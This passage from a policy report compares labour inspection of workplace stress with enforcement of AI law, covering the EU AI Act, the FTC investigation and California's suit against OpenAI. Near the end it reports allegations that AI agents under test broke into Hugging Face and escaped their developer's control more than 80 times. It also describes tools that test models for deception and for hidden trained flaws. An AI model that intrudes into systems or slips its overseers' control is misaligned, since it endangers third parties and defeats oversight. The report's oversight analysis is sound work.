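| Brazil | 3,837,000 | 275,139 | 100 | 14 |

Finland has nearly twice as many inspectors per worker as Austria, but the average Austrian workplace gets visits twice as often because each Austrian inspector makes more than twice as many.

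HSE (2026) reports 14,927 proactive inspections for the year to March 2026, or about 22 for each front-line inspector. At that rate, HSE would need 67 years to inspect one million workplaces. The same inspectors completed more than 5,000 investigations of non-fatal incidents, which take time away from planned visits.

A high number of visits may mean that each one is short. The ILO's *Labour inspection visits per inspector* gives yearly figures of 85 to 160 for Germany and 376 to 444 for the Dominican Republic. An inspector who makes 400 visits a year sees almost two workplaces every working day, which leaves no time for two dozen focus groups. *A Hierarchical Solution Approach for Occupational Health and Safety Inspectors' Task Assignment* (Arikan and Sozen, 2021) describes a slower Turkish programme for makers of cement, glass and ceramics. Twenty inspectors, working in pairs, had nine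 months to visit 328 workplaces, about 33 per pair, and write a report on each.

The formula also treats all workplaces alike. An inspectorate may return to a dangerous foundry every year and never visit an accounting office, so few employers are inspected at the average interval.

### What a thorough inspection costs

The law firm Foot Anstey estimated that the Birmingham investigation would cost the university at least £25,000 and perhaps nearly £50,000, at HSE's rate of £183 an hour. That implies about 140 to 270 hours of inspectors' time. An inspector who spent 1,500 hours a year only on such investigations could complete roughly 5 to 11 of them.

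If all 666 front-line inspectors worked this way and stopped investigating accidents, they could examine about 3,700 to 7,300 employers a year, compared with almost 15,000 proactive inspections now. Most employers would take less time than a university. A care home with 40 staff would not need 24 focus groups, but the inspector would still have to speak to several people in private and compare their accounts with the rota.

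In-depth inspections take more effort, which may help explain why HSE gives stress so little attention despite calling it a priority. HSE lists its inspection targets under the aim of reducing ill health, "with a specific focus on mental health and stress". But the examples it gives for its 11,764 health inspections are noise, muscle and joint disorders, asbestos, dust and health surveillance. According to *HSE is broke* (O'Neill, 2026), 964,000 British workers reported stress, depression or anxiety caused or made worse by work in 2024/25. O'Neill, who edits the campaigning magazine *Hazards*, says that HSE almost never takes enforcement action on stress.

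O'Neill reports that HSE's inspections also fell from 20,200 in 2014/15 to 13,200 in 2024/25, though the number has since recovered somewhat. HSE's chief executive, Sarah Albon, gave MPs two reasons for the fall, according to the British Safety Council's *HSE tells MPs it has been under considerable financial pressure*. HSE had moved staff to sites where a single accident could be a catastrophe, and a hiring freeze a decade ago had left vacancies. When HSE filled them, experienced inspectors spent time training the recruits that they would otherwise have spent on visits, so more money would not have produced more inspections immediately.

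### Complaints and workers' representatives

Complaints reduce the searching an inspectorate has to do, because someone who already knows the workplace has done the first part. O'Neill counts more than 2,700 HSE inspections in 2024/25 that followed intelligence from outside. Complaints data can also reveal patterns that no single complaint shows. Australia's Fair Work Ombudsman, which enforces the law on pay and conditions, uses these patterns to identify higher-risk cases.

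Worker representatives can supply evidence as well as pass on grievances. The ILO observes that active trade unions monitor workplaces from within, which reduces the work for understaffed inspectorates. At an employer without a union, an inspector would have needed many hours to collect the evidence that the Birmingham branch supplied.

An inspectorate that relied only on complaints would hear mainly from workers who know their rights and feel safe enough to use them. A migrant whose visa depends on one employer has much more to lose by complaining than a professor with a permanent post. The ILO therefore advises inspectorates to assume that the most vulnerable workers may not complain, and to balance reactive visits with proactive ones. Even people who complain may not get a visit. ASSP's *10 Facts About the State of Workplace Safety in the US* reports that federal OSHA inspected the workplace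 after only 40 per cent of formal complaints.

Protecting complainants takes staff time too. Portuguese inspectors visit in pairs, so that one can look into the complaint while the other asks about unrelated matters to conceal the reason for the visit. EU-OSHA found that inspectors agreed that this practice was valuable, but had no statistics on its effects. Sending a second inspector also makes each visit more expensive and uses time that inspector could have spent visiting another workplace.

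### Reports of accidents and illness

Employers must usually report deaths and serious injuries, so an inspectorate can identify some dangerous workplaces before visiting them. But the reports are incomplete. American employers reported nearly 3.1 million injuries and illnesses in 2024, while the AFL-CIO estimates the true number in private industry at 5.0 to 7.5 million a year.

Reporting works even less well for psychosocial hazards, because a stress-related illness seldom begins with an event that anyone can date. British rules require employers to report a broken arm from an accident at work, but have traditionally excluded work-related stress and suicide. An employer whose staff go on long-term sick leave for stress one after another may therefore have nothing to report.

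An inspectorate could ask employers for totals, such as the number of long absences in each department, instead of individual cases. It would then not have to prove what caused each illness. But totals would favour employers whose staff come to work ill, so a low total should not exempt an employer from inspection.

### Sector campaigns

In a sector campaign, an inspectorate concentrates its visits on industries where it expects the most harm. WorkSafe New Zealand's *WorkSafe strengthens frontline capability and practical support to make work safer* (2026) reports 12,880 workplace assessments in 2025/26, of which 10,465 were in agriculture, construction, forestry and manufacturing. Its staff also give guidance and meet with the industry. Of the surveyed workplaces that had identified improvements after an assessment, 95 per cent said they had made or were making them, but employers may exaggerate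 their progress to a regulator.

Campaigns can also influence firms that no inspector visits. The ILO recommends that inspectorates announce their target industries where appropriate, because employers may fix problems before anyone arrives. This suits psychosocial hazards fairly well, since fixing a rota is an improvement even if the employer rushes to do it before a visit, though hurriedly writing a stress policy achieves much less.

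Concentrating on some sectors means neglecting others. New Zealand's four priority industries have obvious physical dangers, and the remaining 2,415 assessments were left for all other industries, including hospitals, schools and call centres. In Scotland, HSE made 1,444 inspections in 2024/25, including eleven in social care and seven on farms, according to the Department for Work and Pensions' *Health and Safety* (2026). Other bodies inspect some care services, but eleven visits are very few for a sector where distress and violence are common.

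### Predicting where a visit will help

Within a sector, an inspectorate can use statistics to choose individual workplaces. From 1999 to 2014, OSHA ran a programme called Site-Specific Targeting for workplaces outside construction. Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024) explains that OSHA listed the workplaces whose injury rates had been highest two years earlier, then chose some of them at random. According to Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, the programme targeted workplaces with injury rates two to four times the national average.

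Because OSHA chose at random, the effect of inspections could be measured by comparing inspected workplaces with similar ones that it passed over. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, found that an inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a reduction of 9 per cent. They then used machine learning to test two other rules for choosing workplaces. One picks those where an inspection is predicted to prevent the most injuries, and the other picks those predicted to have the most injuries.

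The rules can lead to different choices. Suppose the model predicts 30 injuries at a warehouse whose managers would ignore an inspector, and 20 at another whose managers would respond by fixing their loading bay. The inspector would visit the warehouse with 20 predicted injuries under the first rule and the one with 30 under the second.

*Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2024) estimates that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries with the same number of inspections by choosing the workplaces where visits would prevent the most injuries. Choosing the workplaces with the most expected injuries would have prevented nearly as many. The gain over a decade would have been up to 16,000 more injuries prevented and nearly $1 billion in social benefits. These figures are calculations, not results of a programme OSHA has tried.

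Old injury rates are a weak guide partly because conditions change, and partly because a workplace can have a bad year by chance, after which its injuries will probably fall whether or not an inspector comes. Predicting current injuries corrects for some of this. It is also easier to defend in public than predicting which employers will respond to a visit, because a regulator that chose only responsive employers would not inspect those who refuse to change. The two approaches perform almost equally well, so expected injuries seem the better basis for most inspectorates. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that either kind of model can raise concerns about transparency and fairness.

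Psychosocial hazards are harder to predict because inspectorates have no good record of past harm for a model to learn from. Survey scores might help a model predict workload problems, but the Norwegian home care survey suggests that a model using role clarity scores would learn mostly from chance differences. Any model that learns from employers' own records will also tend to favour employers who under-report, so an inspectorate should keep choosing some workplaces at random. Random visits can reveal problems the model misses, and they give even employers with excellent figures a reason to stay alert.

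### Publicity and fees

An inspectorate can also make one visit affect many employers by publishing what it found. In 2009 OSHA began issuing press releases about workplaces with large penalties, generally above a cutoff of about $40,000. *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), by Matthew Johnson, an economist who also worked on the targeting study, compares what happened around workplaces with penalties just above and just below the cutoff. Penalties of nearly the same size implied similar offences, but only those above the cutoff usually led to a press release.

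After OSHA issued a press release about one workplace, its inspectors found 73 per cent fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres. Johnson calculated that OSHA would have needed 210 additional inspections to improve compliance as much as a single press release did. The effect depends on employers learning about the case and fearing similar treatment, so it might fade if press releases became routine.

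Publicity could be useful for psychosocial hazards, where each inspection costs so much. The union published HSE's letter to Birmingham, and law firms then used the case to warn other employers about their stress risk assessments. Nobody appears to have measured whether those employers changed anything, and some may only have improved their record-keeping.

Charging inspected firms covers the cost of inspectors' time but does not increase the number of inspectors. Under HSE's Fee for Intervention scheme, an employer in material breach of the law pays for the hours HSE spends on the case, while one that complies pays nothing. This spares taxpayers and gives employers a financial reason to comply, but it also gives the inspectorate a financial interest in finding breaches. Psychosocial inspections take a long time, which raises the fee, so an employer may think it excessive when the inspector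 finds only a missing document.

### Who is available to inspect AI

In 2025 the European Commission reported that its AI Office had more than 125 staff. The office supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act, but its staff also work on research funding, innovation and policy, which leaves far fewer than 125 to examine models. Britain's AI Security Institute reported more than 100 technical staff that year. It tests advanced models but has no statutory power to enter a company or order changes.

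National staffing is harder to count. Article 70 of the AI Act requires each member state to give its authorities enough permanent staff with expertise in AI, data protection, fundamental rights and product safety. Many governments missed the August 2025 deadline for naming these authorities. Several have divided the work among existing regulators for telecoms, consumer products, data protection and finance, whose officials also have other duties. Counting all these officials as AI inspectors would overstate how many there are, just as counting every Portuguese labour inspector as a specialist in stress would.

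Whether these numbers are enough depends on what the authority has to examine. The AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 advanced models by December 2025, in about two years. At that pace, a staff of 100 can keep up with the leading developers, but it could not visit every employer that uses a program to rank job applicants.

### New York's reliance on complaints

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144, the city's law on automated hiring tools, mainly by responding to complaints. The law requires employers to publish a summary of the tool's yearly bias audit and to notify applicants at least ten business days before using the tool.

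*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (5 per cent) and notices to applicants from 13 (3 per cent). The researchers did not conclude that all the others had broken the law, which covers only tools that play a large enough part in a decision and lets each employer judge whether its own tool does. An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has no such tool, has decided that the law does not apply, or is ignoring it.

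The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement in December 2025. The department had received only two complaints about hiring tools. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 helpline never reached the right department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

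Receiving only two complaints is poor evidence that the law was working, because most applicants could learn only from the notice that a program had ranked them, and hardly any employers had published one. Applicants were therefore least likely to complain about the employers most likely to break the law.

The helpline is the easiest part to fix, but handling calls better would not help people who never learn about the tool. The city could require every large employer to declare each year whether it uses one and, if it claims an exemption, to explain why. Officials could then check a random sample of the declarations, including some from employers who say they use no tool. Proving that a declaration was false would be easier than proving that an employer should have done an audit it says it didn't need.

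### Incident reports and whistleblowers in AI law

Article 73 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority where the incident happened. A serious incident includes death, serious harm to health, serious damage to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report as soon as it has established that the system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. The time limits run from the moment it learns of the incident:

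- 15 days in general
- 10 days for a death
- 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure

A deployer that identifies a serious incident must inform the provider and the authority.

Article 73 is broader than most accident reporting because it also covers fundamental rights. If a hiring program unlawfully rejects women, the provider may have to report it even though nobody has been injured. But someone first has to notice the pattern, which a single rejected applicant cannot do. The provider also makes the initial decision about whether a causal link between the system and the incident is reasonably likely, much as employers in New York decide whether their tools fall under the law there. Most companion chatbots are not high-risk systems under the Act, so their providers would generally have no duty under this article to report a user's growing dependence.

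California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. This requirement resembles the duty to report a factory explosion and, like the rest of SB 53, does little about diffuse harm.

Whistleblowers can reveal hazards before an incident. An engineer may know that the company cancelled a test or released a model despite a bad result, which an outside complainant would struggle to discover. SB 53 protects employees who work on the most serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. The AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act, and the AI Office opened a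 confidential reporting channel in November 2025.

These protections do not replace a union, which can raise a matter in its own name, as one did at Birmingham, so that no single member has to take the risk. An engineer on a team of five may be easy to identify even from an anonymous report, because few people knew about the cancelled test. An authority could hide the source better by requesting the same test records from several companies at once, much as labour inspectors mix complaint-led visits with routine ones.

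The Act also lets any person or organisation complain to a market surveillance authority if they have grounds to think someone has broken the Act's rules. Consumer groups could use this right to combine many weak individual suspicions into one well-documented complaint. They would need money and technical help, since they have no members inside the provider.

### Naming AI companies and charging them

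Some evidence suggests that AI companies respond to publicity. In 2018 an audit called Gender Shades named three firms whose face analysis software misjudged the gender of darker-skinned women much more often than that of lighter-skinned men. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test and found that all three firms had released new versions, and that their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points.

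Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not tested, had error rates of 31 and 23 per cent for the same group. They may have improved since that audit, but the publicity about their competitors had not been enough to solve the problem, whereas OSHA's press releases evidently influenced firms they did not name. An AI authority might therefore have to name every provider it tests, including those that do well, so that buyers can compare them.

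Fees are easier to arrange for AI than for small workplaces because the leading providers are rich. The Digital Services Act lets the European Commission charge very large platforms a yearly supervisory fee of up to 0.05 per cent of their worldwide net income. Platforms pay whether or not the Commission finds a breach, which avoids the conflict of interest in HSE's scheme. The fee also brings in money before an investigation begins, so the authority can recruit specialists in advance.

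### One examination for many deployments

AI authorities have an advantage over labour inspectorates because a fault found in one employer's hiring program also affects other employers that use the same version. A labour inspector who has seen one call centre still has to visit another with the same owner, since the two can have very different managers.

Suppose 20 providers sell hiring programs to 40,000 employers. Twenty inspectors who each made 50 visits a year would need 40 years to reach every employer. If a thorough examination of one program took 300 hours, four inspectors could examine all 20 programs every year. If one provider then corrected its program, that could protect applicants at thousands of employers without inspectors visiting those employers.

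The saving shrinks if the programs change often. If each program had a major new version every three months and each version needed a full examination, the authority would need 16 inspectors instead of four. It could reduce this number by repeating only the tests that a change might affect, provided it could trust the provider's description of the change. An error by the authority also has wider effects, because a fault it misses in one program remains in use at every customer.

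Examining the program cannot show whether employers misuse it, for example by rejecting everyone below a certain rank. The authority can find out whether such misuse is common by visiting a random sample of the 40,000 employers. If 5 per cent of them misuse the program, the probability that a sample of n employers contains no case is about 0.95ⁿ. For 59 employers this is just under 5 per cent, so the authority has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one case, provided its inspectors can recognise misuse. In this example, 59 visits would take one inspector a little over a year.

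The sample would show that a problem exists but not which employers outside it are affected. The authority could require the provider to change the program for all employers, for example so that nobody can reject applicants in bulk without opening their applications. A labour inspectorate that found overload in 5 per cent of call centres would have no common supplier to approach.

### Automated checks

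Computers can already do some of a labour inspector's work. Portuguese inspectors told EU-OSHA that they could check whether employers comply with the limits on fixed-term contracts by comparing their social security declarations, without visiting anyone. This works because the law sets a number and the employer has already reported the facts. Inspectors can't check psychosocial hazards this way, because no database records, for example, why a nurse dreads the night shift.

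Inspection can be automated more for an AI system than for a workplace because another program can question the system directly. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model plays the user and simulates the surroundings while another grades the resulting conversations. Anthropic tried it on 14 models with 111 scenarios, on topics including deception and flattery. Human testers would have needed far longer to hold and read as many conversations. People still have to choose the scenarios, and they have to check a sample of the grades because the grading model may share the faults of the model it grades.

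Detecting a known type of behaviour is easier than finding out what is wrong without a hint. In July 2025 Anthropic tested an AI agent on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to have a hidden flaw. A single investigation found the underlying cause 13 per cent of the time, and combining the findings of many investigations raised this to 42 per cent. Models have improved greatly since then, so these rates are probably out of date, but the gain from repetition remains relevant. An authority can run a hundred automated investigations overnight, far more than the number of inspectors it could send to one office.

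Automated tests could also help an authority decide where to send its inspectors. Suppose it tests 10,000 deployed systems, of which 1 per cent have a serious fault, with a tool that detects 90 per cent of the faulty systems and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the sound ones. The tool flags 90 faulty systems and 495 sound ones. Only 15 per cent of the flagged systems have a fault, so the authority should not punish anyone based on the test alone. But twelve inspectors, each making 50 visits a year, could check all 585 within a year. If they chose systems at random, they would need about 9,000 visits to find 90 faulty ones.

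## Notices, fines and prosecutions

When inspectors find a breach, labour inspectorates can make the duty holder correct it through measures ranging from advice to a criminal trial. They usually start with the milder ones.

### From advice to prosecution

The table uses the British and Australian names for these measures. Enforceable undertakings are mainly Australian.

| Measure | When an inspectorate can use it | Effect |
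|---|---|---|
| Advice | At any time | None in law |
| Improvement notice | An inspector believes the employer is breaking the law, or has broken it and will probably do so again | The employer must correct the breach by a set date |
| Prohibition notice | An inspector believes an activity carries a risk of serious injury | The activity stops until the employer has removed the risk |
| Enforceable undertaking | The employer offers a written promise of specific improvements | The regulator does not prosecute while the promise is in force, and a court can enforce it |
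| Prosecution | The evidence would satisfy a criminal court | A conviction, usually with a fine, and in rare cases prison for a manager |

Under Britain's 1974 Act, an improvement notice must name the legal provision, explain why the inspector thinks the employer is breaking it, and allow at least 21 days to comply. An appeal to a tribunal within that time suspends the notice. A prohibition notice, which stops the work, normally stays in force during an appeal. Ignoring either kind of notice is a crime. A notice therefore makes a vague duty precise, because a prosecutor can show that the employer did not do what the notice required without having to argue about what "safe" means.

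An inspector can issue a prohibition notice if there is a risk of serious personal injury, even if nobody has broken the law. The Act's definition of personal injury includes damage to a person's mental condition, so an inspector could legally stop work that was making people seriously ill with stress.

The best-known theory of how to use these measures comes from *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite. They drew the measures as a pyramid, with persuasion at the wide base and the harshest sanctions at the tip, because they expected most cases to end near the bottom. A regulator should begin with persuasion, which is cheap and does not antagonise well-meaning firms. The regulator moves up a step if the firm refuses to cooperate, and back down if it then cooperates. Persuasion works better when the firm knows that the regulator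 could impose much harsher sanctions.

Ayres and Braithwaite took this strategy partly from game theory, where it is called tit for tat. When two players meet repeatedly, a player who rewards cooperation and punishes cheating tends to do better than one who is always lenient or always harsh. They also worried that a regulator on friendly terms with a firm might become too lenient, so they proposed giving unions and similar groups the same information as the regulator, a seat in the negotiations and the right to sue.

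The theory depends on inspectors and employers meeting repeatedly. An employer who sees an inspector once in 67 years has little reason to build a reputation for cooperating. The theory therefore fits large hospitals and dangerous foundries, which inspectors visit often, much better than small offices. It may fit the leading AI providers better still, since there are few of them and an authority would deal with each one every year.

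### When breaking the law pays

Gary Becker, an economist, put the logic of deterrence into its standard form in 1968. A firm that cares only about money complies with the law when:

p × F > C

Here p is the probability that the authority detects and punishes a breach in a given year, F is the penalty, and C is the yearly cost of complying.

Suppose a British call centre needs two more operators, at £30,000 a year each, to bring its workload down to a safe level. If HSE visits once in 67 years, the chance of a visit in any year is about 1.5 per cent. If half of such visits uncovered the overload, the yearly chance of detection would be about 0.75 per cent. For hiring to be cheaper than risking the penalty, the penalty would have to exceed £60,000 / 0.0075, or £8 million. A fine of £200,000 would add £1,500 a year to the employer's expected costs, so the employer would save £58,500 a year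 on average by leaving the posts empty.

An inspectorate that starts with notices weakens deterrence at first. If a first visit usually ends in an order to comply, a purely calculating employer should wait for the order, because being caught costs little beyond HSE's fee. After the notice, the inspector knows about the breach and will probably check whether the employer has corrected it. If the chance of a check and a prosecution is now 80 per cent, the expected penalty is 0.8 × £200,000, or £160,000, and the two operators cost less. The notice changes the employer's behaviour by raising p, while F stays the same.

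The condition leaves out several factors. Many employers comply because it is the law or they think it right, and others break the law without knowing it. Hiring the extra operators may save as much as it costs if fewer people resign. A director who fears prison is not weighing money. A fine on a hospital or a court comes out of a public budget.

For psychosocial hazards, the most serious omission is that employers can comply on paper. A generic stress policy and risk assessment might cost the call centre £3,000. If inspectors check only documents, these would bring p close to zero without changing the workload. Raising the fine would not help, because it would only give the employer more reason to buy the documents. Inspectors would have to talk to operators or check the call queue.

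### Why stress cases seldom go far

HSE issued its first improvement notice on stress in 2003, almost three decades after the 1974 Act. It went to West Dorset General Hospitals NHS Trust after complaints about bullying and long working hours. Personnel Today reports that the notice rapidly improved how the trust managed stress, though this may not have meant shorter hours. The second such notice went to another hospital trust, United Lincolnshire. More than twenty years after the West Dorset notice, HSE's letter to the University of Birmingham was milder than an improvement notice. Stress cases may become more common, since HSE has said its inspections will focus more on psychological ill health from 2026 (Leeman, 2026, *World Day for Safety and Health at Work 2026*).

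Proof is one obstacle to prosecuting psychosocial hazards. British prosecutors do not have to show that anyone fell ill, because exposing employees to a risk is an offence in itself, but they must convince a criminal court that the risk was real. After an accident, an injury such as a crushed hand is usually enough evidence. When an employee has depression, the defence can point to a divorce, an earlier illness or colleagues who did the same job without harm.

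The legal standard is also open to argument. Since a Court of Appeal judgment of 1949, *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a precaution has been "reasonably practicable" unless the money, time and trouble it requires are grossly disproportionate to the risk. An inspector can look up the price of a machine guard and knows the injuries the machine can cause, but nobody can say with similar confidence how many cases of depression two more operators would prevent. The Act makes the employer prove that it could not reasonably have done more, which helps the prosecution, but an inspector may still hesitate to start a case whose outcome is so hard to predict. Brazil's private schools raised the same difficulty as employers when they complained that nobody had said which failures deserve a fine.

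Inspectors may also be reluctant because the obvious remedies are decisions that employers normally make. Ordering an employer to hire staff, drop a sales target or move a manager would require knowing the business better than most inspectors do, and the employer would probably appeal. It is much safer to order a risk assessment and let the employer choose the measures, but the employer can then choose the cheapest ones the inspector will accept.

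### The prosecution of Court Services Victoria

In the Australian state of Victoria, one psychosocial case led to the criminal conviction of Court Services Victoria. This body runs the state's courts, including the Coroners Court, which investigates unexpected deaths. WorkSafe Victoria's *Court body fined almost $380,000 for deadly work culture* (2023) describes conditions at the Coroners Court between December 2015 and September 2018. Staff worked with traumatic material under heavy workloads and conflicting demands. They made many complaints of bullying, favouritism, verbal abuse, intimidation, invasions of privacy and threats to their careers. Several went on leave with anxiety, stress or post-traumatic stress, and some never returned. The court's principal in-house solicitor had been diagnosed with work-related major depression and had been on leave for three months when she took her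 own life in September 2018.

Court Services Victoria pleaded guilty to a single charge of failing to keep its workplace safe. It admitted that it had no adequate process for identifying psychological risks and had never adequately assessed them. On 19 October 2023, the Melbourne Magistrates' Court convicted it, fined it A$379,157 (about £200,000 at the time) and ordered it to pay A$13,863 in costs.

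The prosecution relied on the missing risk assessment, as enforcement later did at Birmingham. The charge was failing to keep the workplace safe, so the prosecution did not have to prove that the workplace had caused the suicide. Because of the guilty plea, no court had to decide how heavy a workload must be before it is criminal, which limits the case's value as a precedent.

In its *Response to the Worksafe Sentence* (2023), Court Services Victoria accepted that it had been properly held to account. It listed changes made since 2018, including a director of health, safety and wellbeing, injury management advisers and a project lead for vicarious trauma (harm from exposure to other people's trauma). The fine came five years after the death and cannot have caused these earlier changes, though the investigation may have.

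### Rules that mention workload

Some regulators have tried to make psychosocial breaches easier to identify by writing more specific rules. Sweden did so with its provisions on the organisational and social work environment (AFS 2015:4), which took effect in 2016 and are now part of a broader set of regulations. An employer must ensure that assigned tasks do not create an unhealthy workload, which means matching resources to the demands of the work. Workers must know what results the employer expects, which tasks to put first when there isn't time for all of them, and whom to ask for help.

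The rule on priorities is easy to inspect. An inspector on a hospital ward can ask three nurses what they should leave undone on a busy evening. If they do not know or their answers differ, the inspector has good evidence of a breach without measuring anyone's stress. The Swedish inspectorate can also attach a conditional fine to an order, which sets in advance what the employer will pay for ignoring the order.

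Victoria's psychological health regulations, in force since December 2025, require employers to identify psychosocial hazards and eliminate the risks as far as reasonably practicable. If employers cannot eliminate a risk, they must reduce it by changing the work, such as its design, management, systems or environment. They may rely on information and training alone only if none of those changes is reasonably practicable. If they combine training with other measures, training must not be the main one.

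If an employer identifies overload and then offers a resilience course, an inspector in Victoria can cite the rule against relying on training, and the employer has to explain why it could not change the rota or the targets. A British inspector would have to argue under a general duty that the course is inadequate. Neither the Swedish nor the Victorian rules set a maximum workload, so the inspector still has to judge whether any change is large enough.

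### Orders and fines under the EU's AI Act

Most of the powers the AI Act gives national market surveillance authorities resemble those of a labour inspectorate. The authorities can demand documents, inspect premises without notice, and obtain and test products. For high-risk systems, they can also see the data the provider used to train and test the system, and its source code if other evidence is not enough.

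If a system breaks the rules and presents a risk, Article 79 lets the authority order the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. A British improvement notice allows at least 21 days. Fifteen working days is enough to switch off a feature but hardly enough to retrain and test a model. For high-risk systems, Article 82 also lets the authority demand changes when the system complies with the Act. It is the closest equivalent to a prohibition notice because neither requires a breach.

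The Digital Omnibus on AI amendments changed who enforces the Act and when. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the AI Office alone supervises AI systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines, and most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. A model developer's own chatbot would usually fall to the AI Office. National authorities remain responsible for most other systems and for deployers outside the provider's corporate group, such as the supermarket chain that uses a hiring program.

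AI Office officials may enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms for the duration of an inspection, with police help if the company resists. They must first obtain a judge's permission where national law requires it. The AI Office can also make a company's commitments binding, much like an enforceable undertaking. It can impose penalties that grow until the company complies, and recover the full cost of enforcement from operators that break the rules. However, the power of entry covers only premises in the EU, and many leading providers keep their engineers and records in California.

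The table shows when the main rules apply. Each maximum fine is the higher of the two amounts, or the lower for small firms. Percentages are of worldwide yearly turnover.

| Rule | Applies from | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| Practices the 2024 Act prohibits, such as harmful manipulation | February 2025 | €35 million or 7% |
| New ban on systems that generate intimate images without consent, or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 | €35 million or 7% |
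| Duties of providers of general-purpose models | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 for new systems, 2 December 2026 for older ones | €15 million or 3% |
| High-risk uses, such as ranking job applicants | 2 December 2027 | €15 million or 3% |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 | €15 million or 3% |

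*Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the date for the new ban. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) has the dates for marking content.

The rules on high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026. EU lawmakers postponed them because technical standards were late and governments had been slow to set up their authorities. The delay covers the provider's risk management under Article 9 and the deployer's impact assessment under Article 27. Another part of the Act covers post-market monitoring and incident reporting, but these duties apply only to high-risk systems, and the rule that defines those systems is also postponed. As of December 2026, an authority therefore cannot fine the seller of a hiring program for failing to assess the program's risks.

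Some programs will be exempt for longer. Under the European Union's amending text, a type of high-risk system already on the market by the relevant date may stay there without meeting the new requirements as long as its design does not change significantly. The provider of a badly biased program may then have a reason not to redesign it thoroughly, because doing so would make all the obligations apply.

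Once the duties apply, the fines are large enough to satisfy the deterrence condition at fairly low rates of detection. For a provider with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine of 3 per cent is €300 million. If compliance cost €15 million a year, it would be cheaper than risking the full fine whenever the yearly chance of that fine was above 5 per cent. But an authority would rarely impose the maximum, and the provider, like the call centre, could try to lower the chance of detection with good paperwork.

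### American enforcement under general law

The United States has no national counterpart to the AI Act, so American authorities have turned to laws that protect consumers and the public. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it misleads people about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes substantial harm that people cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh.

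The FTC opened an investigation of AI companies in summer 2026 (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). On 14 October it sent Anthropic and OpenAI each a demand of more than 50 pages. It wanted documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies (Curi, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, 2026). Twelve days later it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Curi, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

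The FTC can compare what a company promised with what it did by asking for marketing materials alongside incident records. HSE used a similar method when it held the University of Birmingham to its own stress policy. The method works less well against a company that promises little, so the FTC would have to rely on unfairness, which requires evidence of substantial harm.

The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first breach of these broad rules. It usually obtains an order instead, often lasting 20 years, and can seek penalties if the company breaks it. Its data security orders commonly require an outside assessor to examine the company every two years, much like an improvement notice with long-term follow-up. In 2023 the agency used an order against a deployer of AI, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. The order barred the chain for five years from using facial recognition for security, after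 its system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters.

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a July attack in which AI agents that the company was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, and that OpenAI learned of it only from Hugging Face. It also states that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

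Bonta relies on two general laws, one against unfair competition and one against public nuisances. He argues that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, broke its own internal policies and endangered anyone with a computer connected to the internet. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found, and pointed to its stronger safeguards and the technical and independent reports it has published, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

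The size of any fine depends mainly on how the court counts violations. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation, a single defendant would owe $200,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. Californian courts have sometimes counted one violation for each person misled, and on that basis a defendant that misled a million people would owe $2.5 billion.

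Bonta has asked for an order to change how OpenAI tests its models, which would matter more than a small fine. But he has to persuade a judge first, whereas a labour inspector issues the notice directly and the employer has to appeal. He also says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with only "a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. Labour inspectors have a simpler response when an employer withholds records, because obstructing them is an offence.

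The California case concerns cyberattacks, which are closer to industrial accidents than to overload. Other American suits concern harms closer to psychosocial ones. Boone reports that at least eight states had already sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT hurts children, encourages paranoia and has coached users towards suicide or violence. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving it.

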